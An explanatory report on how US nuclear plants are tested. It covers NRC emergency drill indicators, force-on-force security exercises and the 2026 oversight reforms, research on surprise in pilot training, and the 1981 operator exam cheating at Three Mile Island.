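The NRC follows each plant's drills through performance indicators. The plants calculate these themselves every quarter, using rules in an industry guideline, NEI 99-02, that the NRC accepts. Two concern the people. Both cover the previous eight quarters:

Drill and exercise performance (%) = 100 × timely and accurate classifications, notifications and recommendations ÷ all opportunities to make one

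Drill participation (%) = 100 × key emergency staff who took part in a qualifying drill, exercise or real event ÷ all key emergency staff

| Indicator | Green | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill and exercise performance | 90% or more | 70% to just under 90% | Under 70% |
| Drill participation | 80% or more | 60% to just under 80% | Under 60% |

Green means that the plant gets only the normal level of inspection. A white or yellow result can bring more.

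Most plants report drill performance well above 90 percent. According to the NRC staff paper from February, every indicator that left green at any US plant between 2015 and 2024 concerned disturbances in plant operation, so no plant fell below 90 percent on drill performance or 80 percent on participation in those ten years. US plants may be good at drills, but an indicator that every plant passes can't distinguish good plants from mediocre ones, and there are reasons to think this one is easy to pass.

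The performance figure combines easy and hard decisions. A plant might have 100 opportunities in two years: 45 classifications, 45 notifications and 10 recommendations to protect the public. If it got every recommendation wrong and everything else right, it would score 90 percent and stay green. A real plant is unlikely to do this, and inspectors would object if one did. But the figure gives no extra weight to the recommendations, although they are the rarest of the three actions and matter most to people living nearby.

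The plant also decides in advance which drills and simulator sessions will count, and its own evaluators grade them. Real emergencies count too, but they are rare. The participation figure is even looser, because staff can get credit for a drill as a coach, evaluator or controller. Someone can therefore satisfy the indicator without having done the job under pressure in two years.

Neither indicator measures how quickly staff arrive in an emergency. A plant could call in its emergency staff on a Sunday night, find half the positions empty after an hour, and still report the same percentages as before. The failure would go into the plant's corrective action programme, and inspectors who review its call-in arrangements might write a finding. A newer indicator, which the NRC put into effect in January 2025 according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory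 Duties* (2025), covers whether the emergency centres and their equipment are ready, but not who would staff them.

### An exercise that failed

The best-known failed exercise took place at Shoreham, a new plant on Long Island. New York State and Suffolk County refused to take part in its emergency planning because they didn't believe the area could be evacuated. The Long Island Lighting Company trained its own employees to do the county's work, and on 13 February 1986 they did it in front of FEMA evaluators.

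Everyone knew the date of the exercise, but the players didn't know that FEMA would add two simulated road accidents, in which a gravel truck and a fuel truck blocked evacuation routes. News of the blocked roads was slow to get from the people who received the messages to those who could send help or redirect traffic. In 1988 an NRC licensing board ruled that the exercise had exposed fundamental flaws in the emergency plan, including in communications and training.

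The players probably did better on the parts they had rehearsed. Poor communication within the organisation showed up only when something unexpected happened, in this case an event involving just two simulated trucks. This is limited evidence, because it is a single case and utility workers stood in for police and traffic officials. But it suggests that hiding some of the content can reveal a lot even when the date is public, and hiding content is much easier than hiding the date from a whole county.

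Staff who perform poorly in an exercise can be made to repeat it. Under the NRC inspection procedure *Remedial Exercises*, inspectors watch them again to find out how far the problem extends and whether the emergency programme can stay at the normal level of oversight.

### How other countries do it

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority also requires plants to hold a yearly emergency drill, which it grades. Participants generally don't see the scenario beforehand, much as in the United States, but they normally know the date. The larger difference from American practice is that the regulator's own emergency centre takes part and grades how well the plant kept it informed. This is a lesson from the Fukushima accident in 2011, when there was confusion between the plant, the company and the government.

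The French regulator, ASNR, makes some of its inspections without warning, and inspectors can use these visits to have the plant act out part of its emergency plan, sometimes at night. In the United States, the licensee's own planners normally choose when to hold a surprise call-in. They may choose honestly, but they know when many of the engineers will be away, and the results affect them.

Canada's regulator expects each plant to show that the people already on site could cope with an accident until others arrive. The plant should identify the accidents that demand the most staff and validate its minimum shift crew against them. The guidance, REGDOC-2.2.5 (2019), recommends an exercise with only that crew, in which observers check that each task gets done in time. If one field operator is needed in two buildings at once, the plant has to change the procedure or raise the minimum.

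American plants must answer the same question, but on paper. Before the 2011 revision, the NRC asked for comments on whether its rules should be more explicit about the number of emergency staff. It decided to require a detailed analysis showing that nobody on shift has other duties that would prevent them from doing their emergency tasks on time. A 2015 draft of the revised guidance, NRC's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2*, warned that giving emergency functions to operations staff could create competing priorities and delay the response.

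An analysis costs less than a live trial and can cover many more accidents than a plant could act out. But it depends on estimates of how long each task takes, made by people with an interest in not hiring another operator. A live trial would reveal, for example, that a phone call takes nine minutes when the analysis allows three. The Canadian approach seems better for the few worst cases, particularly now that American guidance lets the shift wait longer for help.

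### What changed in 2026

The inspection cuts that the Commission approved in March also affect emergency preparedness. Under the NRC staff's plan, inspectors evaluate a plant's drills, the upkeep of its emergency programme and changes to its emergency plan every two years instead of every year. They also check the drill indicators every two years, as part of one of these inspections. The general exercise procedure now covers exercises that simulate a hostile attack, which previously had a separate procedure.

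Merging the two exercise procedures changes little, since plants must still include hostile action in each eight-year cycle and inspectors still watch the evaluated exercise every two years. The change to drill evaluation matters more because it reduces the NRC's checks on the high scores that plants give their own drills. In these inspections, the NRC watches the smaller drills and checks whether the plant scores itself fairly. There will be about four of them in each eight-year cycle instead of eight. The staff's reason, as with operator inspections, was that inspectors had not found significant problems in the yearly inspections.

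Inspectors may also skip an emergency operations facility or joint information centre that several plants share if they have already inspected it during the same period. This is sensible for the building and equipment but less so for the staff, who would have to deal with a different reactor and different counties depending on which plant had the accident.

The rule that the NRC proposed in July would go further. NRC (2026) presented it as making performance-based emergency planning available to every type of reactor. Large existing plants could then choose it over the detailed list in Appendix E, which has so far been their only option. The proposal would also let new emergency planning zones, the areas that prepare for immediate evacuation or sheltering, extend between about 2 and 10 miles from the reactor. The norm for large plants is now about 10 miles. A smaller zone generally means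 fewer local governments have to practise a prompt response.

New reactors must pass an exercise before they start up, currently within two years of a milestone such as loading fuel. The NRC would remove the time limit so that a construction delay no longer forces a plant to repeat the exercise. It would also let a new reactor share an exercise with an existing one on the same site if their plans are similar. But construction delays can last for years, and some of the people who passed the exercise may have left before fuel is loaded.

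Two less prominent proposals would affect drills more directly. Plants must currently have their whole emergency programme reviewed by people who have no direct responsibility for it. The NRC would keep only a yearly review of how the plant works with outside authorities, because it considers the rest redundant given its own oversight. But it has just halved the frequency of much of that oversight. Either cut might be defensible alone, but together they leave long periods in which nobody independent looks at how a plant grades its drills.

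The other proposal concerns changes to the emergency plan. A plant would have to assess whether a change makes the plan less effective only if the change affects the "risk-significant" standards, which cover functions such as classification, notification, protective actions and staffing. For other changes, it would only have to confirm that the plan still meets the regulations. The standard for drills and exercises isn't among those named, and the regulations don't require a surprise call-in, so a plant could perhaps delete one from its plan without asking the NRC. The NRC might answer that a call-in drill belongs to staffing, which the text allows, but it would be simpler to put the drill in the rule.

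Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August. In September a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects of its reforms on safety, security and independent oversight. The letter also asked the agency to justify each requirement it had changed or removed.

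## How does a force-on-force exercise test a guard force?

A force-on-force exercise is harder to script than an emergency drill because the attackers are also players, and they are trying to win. In a drill, controllers can keep the simulated accident on schedule whatever the players do.

The attackers' numbers, equipment and tactics represent the design basis threat, which the plant must be able to defeat. The NRC made this threat more demanding after September 2001 and keeps its details secret. To win, the attackers must reach and pretend to destroy a complete "target set", the smallest group of equipment or operator actions whose combined loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. If either of two pumps could cool the core alone, the target set would include both.

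A plant's security plan shows where each guard should go during an attack, but not whether they would get there in time or recognise each other on the way. The NRC acknowledged in a February 2026 background paper that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in the plans. For example, inspectors have told plants to improve how guards move and identify targets, so that guards are less likely to shoot one another.

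### From the first visit to the mock attack

The procedure for these inspections isn't public, but the background paper outlines it for exercises that the NRC plans itself, as it did at every plant until this year.

Inspectors prepare in the office and then spend a planning week at the plant. They tour the site, note the number of defenders and their positions, and study the written protective strategy. They then run tabletop drills, using a mock-up of the site to talk through a series of attacks with the plant's staff. These drills also cover what local police and state and federal agencies would do, because none of them take part in the exercise itself.

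The inspectors use what they learn to choose target sets and write scenarios that test possible weak points. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command advise the inspectors. At the end of the week, the inspectors give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, which turns each one into a detailed attack plan called a mission narrative.

Once the inspectors approve the narrative, they give it to the plant licensee, because someone at the plant has to prepare the controllers, who referee the exercise. The licensee's planners write a schedule of events and a "controller matrix", which sets out what each controller has to do. They also decide how to simulate actions that would be unsafe at a nuclear plant, such as setting off an explosive. A few plant employees therefore know the attack plan well before the exercise and have to keep it from the guards.

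The site visits are two weeks apart, which will increase to three from 2027 because plants asked for more time. The attackers use this interval to rehearse. The licensee can also challenge any part of a scenario that it considers unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat. These challenges can be legitimate, but a licensee that expects to lose has an incentive to make them.

During the exercise week, the plant needs two guard forces. One keeps protecting the plant with real weapons and takes no part in the exercise. The other fights the mock attackers with weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses, and sensors on the players register the hits. The NRC supplies this equipment through the Department of Energy, which sets the standard for testing and calibrating it. Controllers follow both sides and may have to call a time-out when something unsafe or confusing happens.

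Afterwards the licensee holds a critique, as it does after an emergency drill, and the inspectors check that the licensee has found the weaknesses they saw. If a weakness is serious, the licensee adds temporary protection while it works out a permanent solution.

Plants must also run their own tactical drills and a force-on-force exercise every year. The NRC has inspected some of these since 2014, in addition to the exercises it leads.

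### What counts as a win

The NRC has used four labels for the outcome. Suppose the target set has three pieces of equipment:

- If the guards stop the attackers before they destroy any of the three, the exercise is **effective**.
- If the attackers destroy one or two before the guards stop them, it is **marginal**.
- If they destroy all three, it is **ineffective**.
- If something went so wrong with the exercise that inspectors can't tell who would have won, it is **indeterminate**.

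An exercise can be indeterminate even when the guards beat the attackers, if they did so in a way that their plant's strategy and training didn't provide for. For example, a guard might leave an assigned post on a hunch and happen to meet the attackers. That may have saved the plant, but it wasn't part of the strategy, and guards on another shift might not do the same.

An ineffective exercise has led only to a green finding, the lowest grade of severity. That seems strange, because a real attack like the simulated one would probably have damaged the fuel. The main consequence for the plant is that it has to correct the problem.

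The NRC has to report the results to Congress every year. The 2023 figures below come from that year's report, the 2024 figures from the *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, and the 2025 figures from the *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which the NRC sent in June 2026.

| Year | Inspections | Exercises held | Effective | Marginal | Ineffective | Indeterminate | Cancelled |
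|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 19 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 33 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures each include one inspection at a fuel factory that handles highly enriched uranium, where the guards must also prevent theft. The 2023 figure for effective exercises includes a re-inspection. Bad weather caused two of the cancellations in 2025, and the autumn government shutdown caused the third.

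Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with never more than two in a year. The reports don't name the plants or explain how their guards lost, because that information could help a real attacker. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a run of good results came from better guards or easier scenarios.

An exercise's overall rating doesn't reflect everything inspectors find. In 2024 they recorded ten findings in force-on-force inspections at power plants, although no exercise that year was rated ineffective.

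### When nearly half the plants lost

The NRC began these tests in 1991 under its Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation programme. At the time, a plant could expect one about every eight years.

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of those 57 (47 percent) the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has criticised the NRC's security rules for more than two decades.

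The guards lost this often even though, as Lyman notes, plants had strengthened their security before the tests. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, also reported in September 2003 that plants often used more guards in the tests than on a normal day, that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and that some players carried rubber guns. Most of these flaws favoured the guards, so plants were probably weaker on an ordinary night than the results suggest. But the NRC chose scenarios to exploit weak points that real attackers might not have found.

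The industry was embarrassed and pressed the NRC to end the programme, which it did in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, and other NRC staff supported it. After the dispute reached the press, the agency restored the programme but began planning a replacement. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik dissented again, calling the proposal a "rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to adopt the industry's plan when the September 2001 attacks made it politically impossible.

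The NRC suspended the exercises after the September 11 attacks while it reviewed its security rules. It relaunched them in November 2004, visiting each plant every three years. Congress made this a legal duty in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act.

Under section 170D, the NRC must conduct security evaluations, including force-on-force exercises, at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The NRC must also mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the result, and make sure plants correct serious defects in their guards' performance.

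Lyman agrees that plants have improved a lot since the 1990s, and he puts the current failure rate at about 5 to 10 percent of plants a year. The NRC's counts suggest the lower end of that range, with three ineffective exercises in 55 inspections from 2023 to 2025. A later section discusses the harder question of how well a good record predicts performance in a real attack.

### The industry's own attackers

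The 2004 relaunch replaced the old attackers with a full-time, trained team, but the NRC let NEI manage the team. NEI hired Wackenhut, a security company that also supplied the guards at nearly half of the country's nuclear plants, so in many exercises Wackenhut employees would attack a plant that their colleagues were defending. Wackenhut guards had also been tipped off before a 2003 test at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant. The conflict-of-interest clause became law in 2005.

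The industry still manages the attackers. NEI runs one team, and Entergy and NextEra, which both own nuclear plants, run the other. In 2019 the Commission agreed to allow more teams, and a licensee may now propose its own for the NRC to review.

A standing team would probably do better than guards borrowed from a neighbouring plant for a week, because it trains together, attacks many different plants, and has to meet the NRC's performance standards. Its members may also be motivated by the enjoyment of winning.

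The mock attackers work for an industry that would like the plants to pass. An attacker might be able to help the guards just by waiting a few seconds too long at a door, which an observer could easily mistake for caution. Partly for this reason, NRC inspectors watch the team's preparation and performance, along with Special Operations advisers, who as soldiers are well placed to notice a half-hearted attack.

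The NRC identifies three safeguards against conflicts of interest: the mock adversary force, the standard laser equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little input from the plant. An industry team is easier to trust when the NRC has chosen where the team attacks and approved how, and when neither side can tamper with the equipment that records the hits. According to the background paper, the NRC uses none of the three safeguards when it observes an exercise that the licensee runs.

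### What the Commission decided in April 2026

In 2014, the NRC reduced the number of exercises it leads at each plant from three to two per three-year cycle and started observing a plant-run exercise as well. On 1 January 2026, it reduced the number to one and, to compensate, began inspecting a plant-run exercise more closely.

A month later, NRC staff asked to go back to two NRC-led exercises. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed holding both in a single visit and no longer observing a plant-run exercise. The staff argued that a single exercise could end quickly, test only one narrow line of attack and leave most of the guards with little to do. If bad weather or a controller's mistake spoiled it, the inspectors would have to come back. Holding two exercises in one visit would also make better use of the attackers and equipment already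 on site.

In a memorandum dated 2 April, the Commission accepted most of the package but not the second exercise. It also added an end to NRC-led exercises, which the staff hadn't proposed.

| | Until the end of 2025 | Staff proposal | Commission's decision for 2026–2028 | Commission's decision after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-led exercises in three years | 2 | 2 | 1 | None |
| NRC inspects a plant-run exercise | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, and no other |
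| Who writes the scenario | NRC | Licensee if it wishes, otherwise NRC | Licensee if it wishes, otherwise NRC | Licensee, with details still to come |
| Labels such as "effective" | Yes | No | No | Not specified |

Under the new option for scenarios, the NRC still picks the target sets, the lines of attack and the elements of the design basis threat. The licensee then writes the scenario for the attack on its plant, the controller matrix and the mission narrative, and the NRC reviews them. Previously, the attackers wrote the mission narrative. The NRC staff expect most or all plants to take this option.

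The change also saves inspectors' time. A force-on-force inspection nominally took 393 hours under the old programme. The staff estimate that an inspection with a single exercise will take about 176 hours if the NRC writes the scenario and 112 if the licensee does. They allow two people two days to review a licensee's scenarios. That is not much time to tell whether a plant has written itself an easy test, particularly if the test is easy because something was left out.

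An ineffective exercise will no longer count as a finding in itself. Inspectors will still record weaknesses and check later that the plant has corrected them, and they can still issue findings for other failings. But there will be no formal outcome to put in the annual report to Congress, so the staff expect to change the report's format, and the table of results above may be one of the last.

The staff also told the Commission about two changes that didn't need its approval. First, the industry is developing a scoring system that will cap how many elements of the design basis threat a single scenario can combine. The Department of Energy uses a similar system for its own sites. Second, the exercises will no longer include some tactics that are difficult to simulate fairly, and inspectors will assess those in other ways. Both changes may make exercises more realistic, but they also make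 them easier for the guards to win, or at least rule out some of the hardest versions. The staff conceded that people might conclude that exercises no longer test the full threat.

The current cycle runs to the end of 2028, so the first year without NRC-led exercises should be 2029. By June 2028 the staff must give the Commission a transition plan that covers how to manage without the NRC's laser equipment and the present mock adversary forces. The plan will be an information paper, which doesn't need a vote. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that future changes to the oversight programme will generally reach the Commission this way unless a majority treats one as a policy matter.

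The equipment could be a problem. When the NRC looked into using plants' own laser gear a few years ago, it found that the gear varied too much in safety and capability. The industry said it would rather keep using the NRC's equipment than develop voluntary standards, and the NRC dropped the idea.

### Are the exercises too much like a contest?

The NRC's main complaint was that the old system had created a "win or lose" mindset. Plants argued about scenarios beforehand and disputed the outcome afterwards instead of learning from it. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official interviewed in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), expects both sides to focus more on what they can gain from the exercise once the labels are gone.

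Force-on-force exercises are artificial, and a time-out at the wrong moment can let one side regroup. A label that depends on one controller's ruling can be unfair, and plant managers who fear the label may prefer a cautious performance to one that would teach them more.

However, the NRC already had a label for exercises spoiled by an anomaly, and applied it to five of the 106 exercises from 2023 to 2025. The staff also pointed out that holding only one exercise makes the problem worse, because any artificial element then has more influence on what inspectors see. If plants fought over scenarios when the penalty for losing was only a green finding, they must have cared about the result for other reasons, such as reputation, and some of these will remain.

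The other argument, which Groom made to Nuclear News, is that plants know their facilities better than the NRC does, so their involvement will make scenarios more realistic. This is probably true of details such as which doors stick and how long it takes to cross the site in winter. But a plant's planners could use the same knowledge to design scenarios that avoid whatever they defend badly. The NRC's control over targets and lines of attack limits this until the end of 2028. Whether it keeps that control afterwards depends on the plan.

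The NRC staff modelled the new approach on emergency exercises and operator examinations, where licensees already write the tests. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an emergency scenario can be fair without anyone trying to defeat the plant. A test of the guards needs someone who looks for the plant's weakest point, as an attacker would.

NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) bases the agency's public case for changing the program on 25 years of experience and on concentrating inspection on what matters most to security. The record since 2004 is good, and it is reasonable to spend less on checking plants that keep doing well. But the February background paper found that inspectors were still identifying deficiencies, including ineffective exercises, after many earlier rounds of testing, which seems to be a reason to keep the exercises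 roughly as they were.

The staff were fairly open about the drawbacks of their proposal. The quality of scenarios could vary from plant to plant, and the NRC and licensees could have a new kind of dispute over them. People might think that oversight had become less direct, or that plants were less accountable for correcting weaknesses because losing an exercise no longer brought a violation. The staff described the last two as problems of perception, but this understates them, because a plant that helps to design its own test has more influence over the result.

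The industry wanted to go further than the NRC staff did. In July 2025, and again in September, NEI recommended that the NRC stop leading exercises at operating plants. As a fallback, it would accept a system in which the NRC set the main parameters and approved what the licensee wrote. Some companies also objected that two exercises would increase oversight. The Commission adopted the fallback for three years and most of NEI's original recommendation after that.

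Critics of the decision focus on that later stage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) called the future exercises a "stage-managed event" and compared them to professional wrestling. That description is unfair to the present cycle, in which the NRC still leads an exercise and chooses the target. It could become fair if plants eventually supply the script, the attackers and the equipment while inspectors only watch.

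The Commission told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but in the same memorandum it removed the clearest public measure of that performance. Inspectors will still know when the attackers reach all their targets, and they could keep an internal count. Publishing a count would also be sensible, even with no penalty attached.

### Does watching count as conducting?

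Section 170D states that "the Commission shall conduct security evaluations". A plan would have the NRC observe exercises instead of leading them. Lyman calls this legally dubious, and the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the resulting conflicts of interest would violate what Congress required.

The NRC has a plausible defence. The law requires it to conduct *evaluations* that include exercises, but doesn't specify who must run the exercises. An inspector who watches a plant-run exercise, questions the players and judges the result is arguably conducting an evaluation. The NRC evaluates emergency exercises in much the same way. It has also used attackers from the industry since 2004, and Congress hasn't stopped it.

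The history of section 170D suggests that it requires the NRC to do more than observe the exercises. Shortly before September 2001, the industry proposed that plants run the exercises while the NRC observed. When Congress passed section 170D four years later, the NRC was leading the exercises itself, and Congress was presumably trying to protect that arrangement. If observation were enough to satisfy the law, it would have done little to prevent the plan that its supporters opposed. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so a court would have to decide for itself which interpretation is better.

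The conflict-of-interest clause may be the bigger obstacle. It requires the NRC to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest", but lets the Commission decide what is necessary and appropriate. The agency would still need to explain how it was mitigating the conflict after giving up the three measures it has relied on until now. It could, for example, keep choosing the targets, or require the attackers to come from a company with no connection to the plant. The June 2028 plan would be the natural place to settle this.

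The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to the staff's February paper, which proposed two NRC-led exercises, but their clearance doesn't cover the change that the Commission added.

### The proposed security rule

The rules that these exercises test may also change. The NRC published a 253-page security proposal in June 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026), it covers physical security, staff drug testing and fatigue, storage of spent fuel away from reactors, and handling of classified information. It would reduce the rate of random drug tests and change the training requirements for guards.

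The NRC allowed 30 days for comments on the proposal. The proposal wasn't yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the May 2025 executive order. The existing security requirements therefore still applied then.

Lyman's most serious objection is to how the proposal would define sabotage. By his account, an attack that caused a meltdown as bad as Three Mile Island would no longer count as radiological sabotage if the expected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. The NRC could argue that the public's exposure is what matters, and that a small new reactor might be unable to cause much. At a large existing plant, though, this would mean relying on the containment building and on calculations of how much radioactivity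 would escape, even though the attackers might also be trying to damage the containment. In exercises, the mock attackers now win by destroying equipment whose loss would probably damage the fuel, but under a standard based on doses they might have to do considerably more.

The Union of Concerned Scientists also criticised the NRC for abolishing its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which the agency had created after the 2001 attacks, and argued that the rule was really meant to let owners spend less on guards. The NRC says the rule is meant to remove outdated and duplicative requirements and let plants use newer technology and strategies.

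Performance-based rules can work well for security. A plant might protect itself better with stronger barriers and fewer guards, and a rule that fixes the number of guards would discourage it from trying. But under performance-based rules the NRC would depend more on mock attacks, just as it stops declaring who won and gives the plants a larger role in the exercises.

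## What do advance notice, leaks and cheating do to the results?

When a plant helps to write its own mock attack, more of its employees know the plan and could let it slip to the guards. Even if the plan stays secret, staff may know that a test is coming and when it will start. An operator who knows the date can study and get a good night's sleep, and a manager who knows it can put the strongest crew on shift. Anyone who knows the content can rehearse the answers.

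Nuclear tests in the United States differ in what they hide from the people taking them:

| Test | Do they know it is coming? | Do they know when? | Do they know what it contains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating test on the simulator | Yes | Yes | No, but they know the kinds of event to expect |
| Evaluated emergency exercise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surprise call-in drill | Only that there will be one some day | No | Mostly, since the task is to get to work |
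| Unannounced fire brigade drill | Only that there will be one some day | No | No |
| Force-on-force exercise | Yes | Yes | No, though some of their colleagues do |

Even in a surprise drill, people normally hear that it is a drill once it begins. In a fully covert test, they don't find out until afterwards, if at all, but none of the tests in the table works that way.

### What surprise does to trained people

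The best experiments on surprise come from airlines, whose pilots are also tested regularly in simulators. In 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a test of 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies came in the form they knew from training. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they hadn't practised, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

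All of these pilots would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the familiar versions. But the unfamiliar versions were probably harder to recognise as well as less expected, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. Geven attributed the difference to pilots' lack of practice in recognising an emergency in its various forms.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) came closer to isolating the effect of surprise. Twenty airline pilots were briefed on how to recover from a stall, practised the recovery in a simulator, and then went through the same stall twice. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

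For the announced stall, the researchers told the pilots that something would stall the aircraft when they crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they said the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion. Just before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale displayed low in the cockpit, and the stall began while the pilot was looking away from the instruments. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

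| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it correctly, announced | Pilots who did it correctly, surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots completed fewer steps when surprised, six completed the same number, and none completed more. The average time before a pilot's first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that delay may come from looking away. All the pilots still recovered without exceeding the aircraft's critical limits. Their middling scores for the announced stall suggest they weren't fully trained in the procedure, so thorough training might still protect people against surprise.

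An earlier and larger experiment had no announced version of its surprise stall. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues told 45 Boeing 737 pilots to expect a routine practice approach, then introduced a violent tailwind at 2,100 feet. All the pilots had just been briefed on stall recovery. Ten followed the procedure completely, and 19 held the nose down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it, and couldn't explain why afterwards.

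It isn't clear how much of this was due to surprise, because the procedure was new and airlines had spent years teaching pilots to add power instead of giving priority to lowering the nose. But all 45 pilots knew what they were supposed to do, and a written test would probably have shown that.

A two-second delay would rarely matter to a nuclear crew, because automatic systems handle the start of most accidents. Misunderstanding what is happening at the start could cause a crew much more trouble, as it did at Three Mile Island.

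The operating test is closer to the announced stall than to the surprise one. The crew doesn't know which pump will fail, but it knows something will fail soon and watches the panels accordingly. In the real control room, operators may go months without a serious alarm. A plant could narrow this gap cheaply by occasionally running a simulator session in which nothing goes wrong for an hour or two, or by inserting a fault into a session it had described as routine. Casner gave airlines similar advice: "Change it up and sometimes take them by surprise." Some experimental evidence supports this, since pilots who practise on varied and unpredictable faults seem to cope better with a new one.

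### A test that nobody expects

Tests of airport screeners are covert from beginning to end. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The head of the screening agency lost the post within hours of the report.

In the NRC's force-on-force inspections from 2023 to 2025, by contrast, the attackers destroyed a complete target set in only three of 106 exercises. The guards knew about their tests and the screeners didn't, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap in results to advance notice. A screener looks at thousands of harmless bags and fails by missing one item, whereas a guard force can lose track of an attacker at the fence and still stop the team at the next door. Attackers who use explosives to get through doors are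 also hard to miss for long.

The numbers also measure different things. The inspector general later blamed the airport failures on equipment and procedures as well as human error, so the failures don't reflect the screeners' performance alone. The full results are classified, and the 70 attempts may not have been typical of what screeners face. Measuring the effect of notice would require giving the same people the same task with and without it, as Landman and colleagues did with pilots.

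The airport tests show that covert testing is practical when the test puts nobody in much danger, as when a person carries a fake bomb in a bag.

### The case for notice

A surprise mock attack on a nuclear plant could get somebody killed, because the guards carry loaded weapons and may shoot if they believe the attack is real. The players swap their live ammunition for laser gear beforehand, so they all know an attack is coming. The plant also has to arrange extra shifts well ahead to staff the second guard force.

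Live tests are expensive too. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, where guards fight similar mock battles, officials put the cost of each at $50,000 to $85,000 in 2003. Most of that money would be wasted if a surprise test could not go ahead because a key controller was on holiday. Simulator tests also need some notice, so that another crew can cover the shift.

An announced test is also a reasonable way to find out what people can do at their best. A guard force that loses after knowing the date for weeks would presumably lose on an ordinary night too, so a failure is very informative. A pass is less informative, because the same guards might do worse when they are tired and not expecting an attack.

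The US Department of Energy, which owns Y-12 and the other weapons sites, has tried to get some of the benefits of surprise without the danger. Its independent inspectors have added "limited-notice" tests to their scheduled ones. Sites get little warning of these, and a few "trusted agents" at each site make the safety arrangements without telling the people who will take part. This works best for small tests, such as checking how quickly guards respond to an alarm or whether they know their orders, since a full mock battle still needs weeks of preparation.

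The main contractor for guards at Y-12 found another partial solution around 2001. It recorded where every guard was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions. Everyone might know the date, but managers couldn't fill the best positions just before the attack. NRC inspectors could do something similar by drawing lots on the morning of an exercise to decide which guards take part and which protect the plant. The guards would be just as alert to an attack, but managers would find it harder to pick a winning team.

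### Three Mile Island: copied answers

Two years after the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, operators cheated on the NRC examinations they had to pass to run the undamaged Unit 1. Unit 1 had stayed shut since the accident and could not restart until its owner had enough licensed operators. Operators who failed could lose their jobs.

In April 1981, two shift supervisors cheated on the NRC's examination for senior operators. NRC investigators found striking similarities between their answers, and the company then reported similar answers on some of its own examinations. A licensing board reopened its hearings on the restart and appointed a law professor, Gary Milhollin, to take evidence.

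The NRC Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (1982) identified four people who had definitely cheated: the two supervisors, and two operators who cheated on the company's requalification examinations. The plant's operating engineer admitted giving an answer to another candidate during the April examination. The board also found that in 1979 a supervisor at Unit 2 had handed in a colleague's work on a requalification quiz, and that the station manager had falsely certified him for licence renewal. The last case is particularly worrying because the NRC still relies on plants to certify that their operators have passed requalification.

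The board thought it had probably found almost all the cheating that mattered. Several parties, some hostile to the company, had repeatedly checked the answers for similarities. Operators had testified without hearing one another, and the rumours they passed on had become repetitive. The board estimated that 30 to 40 other licensed staff hadn't cheated, although they easily could have.

The Aamodt family, who opposed the restart at the hearings, objected that this method would miss candidates who had shared ideas instead of wording. The board dismissed this as a rather philosophical argument. It was right that an opportunity to cheat doesn't prove that anyone took it, but the objection was stronger than the board allowed. Comparing answers catches careless copying but would probably have missed an operator who heard the answer in the corridor and reworded it.

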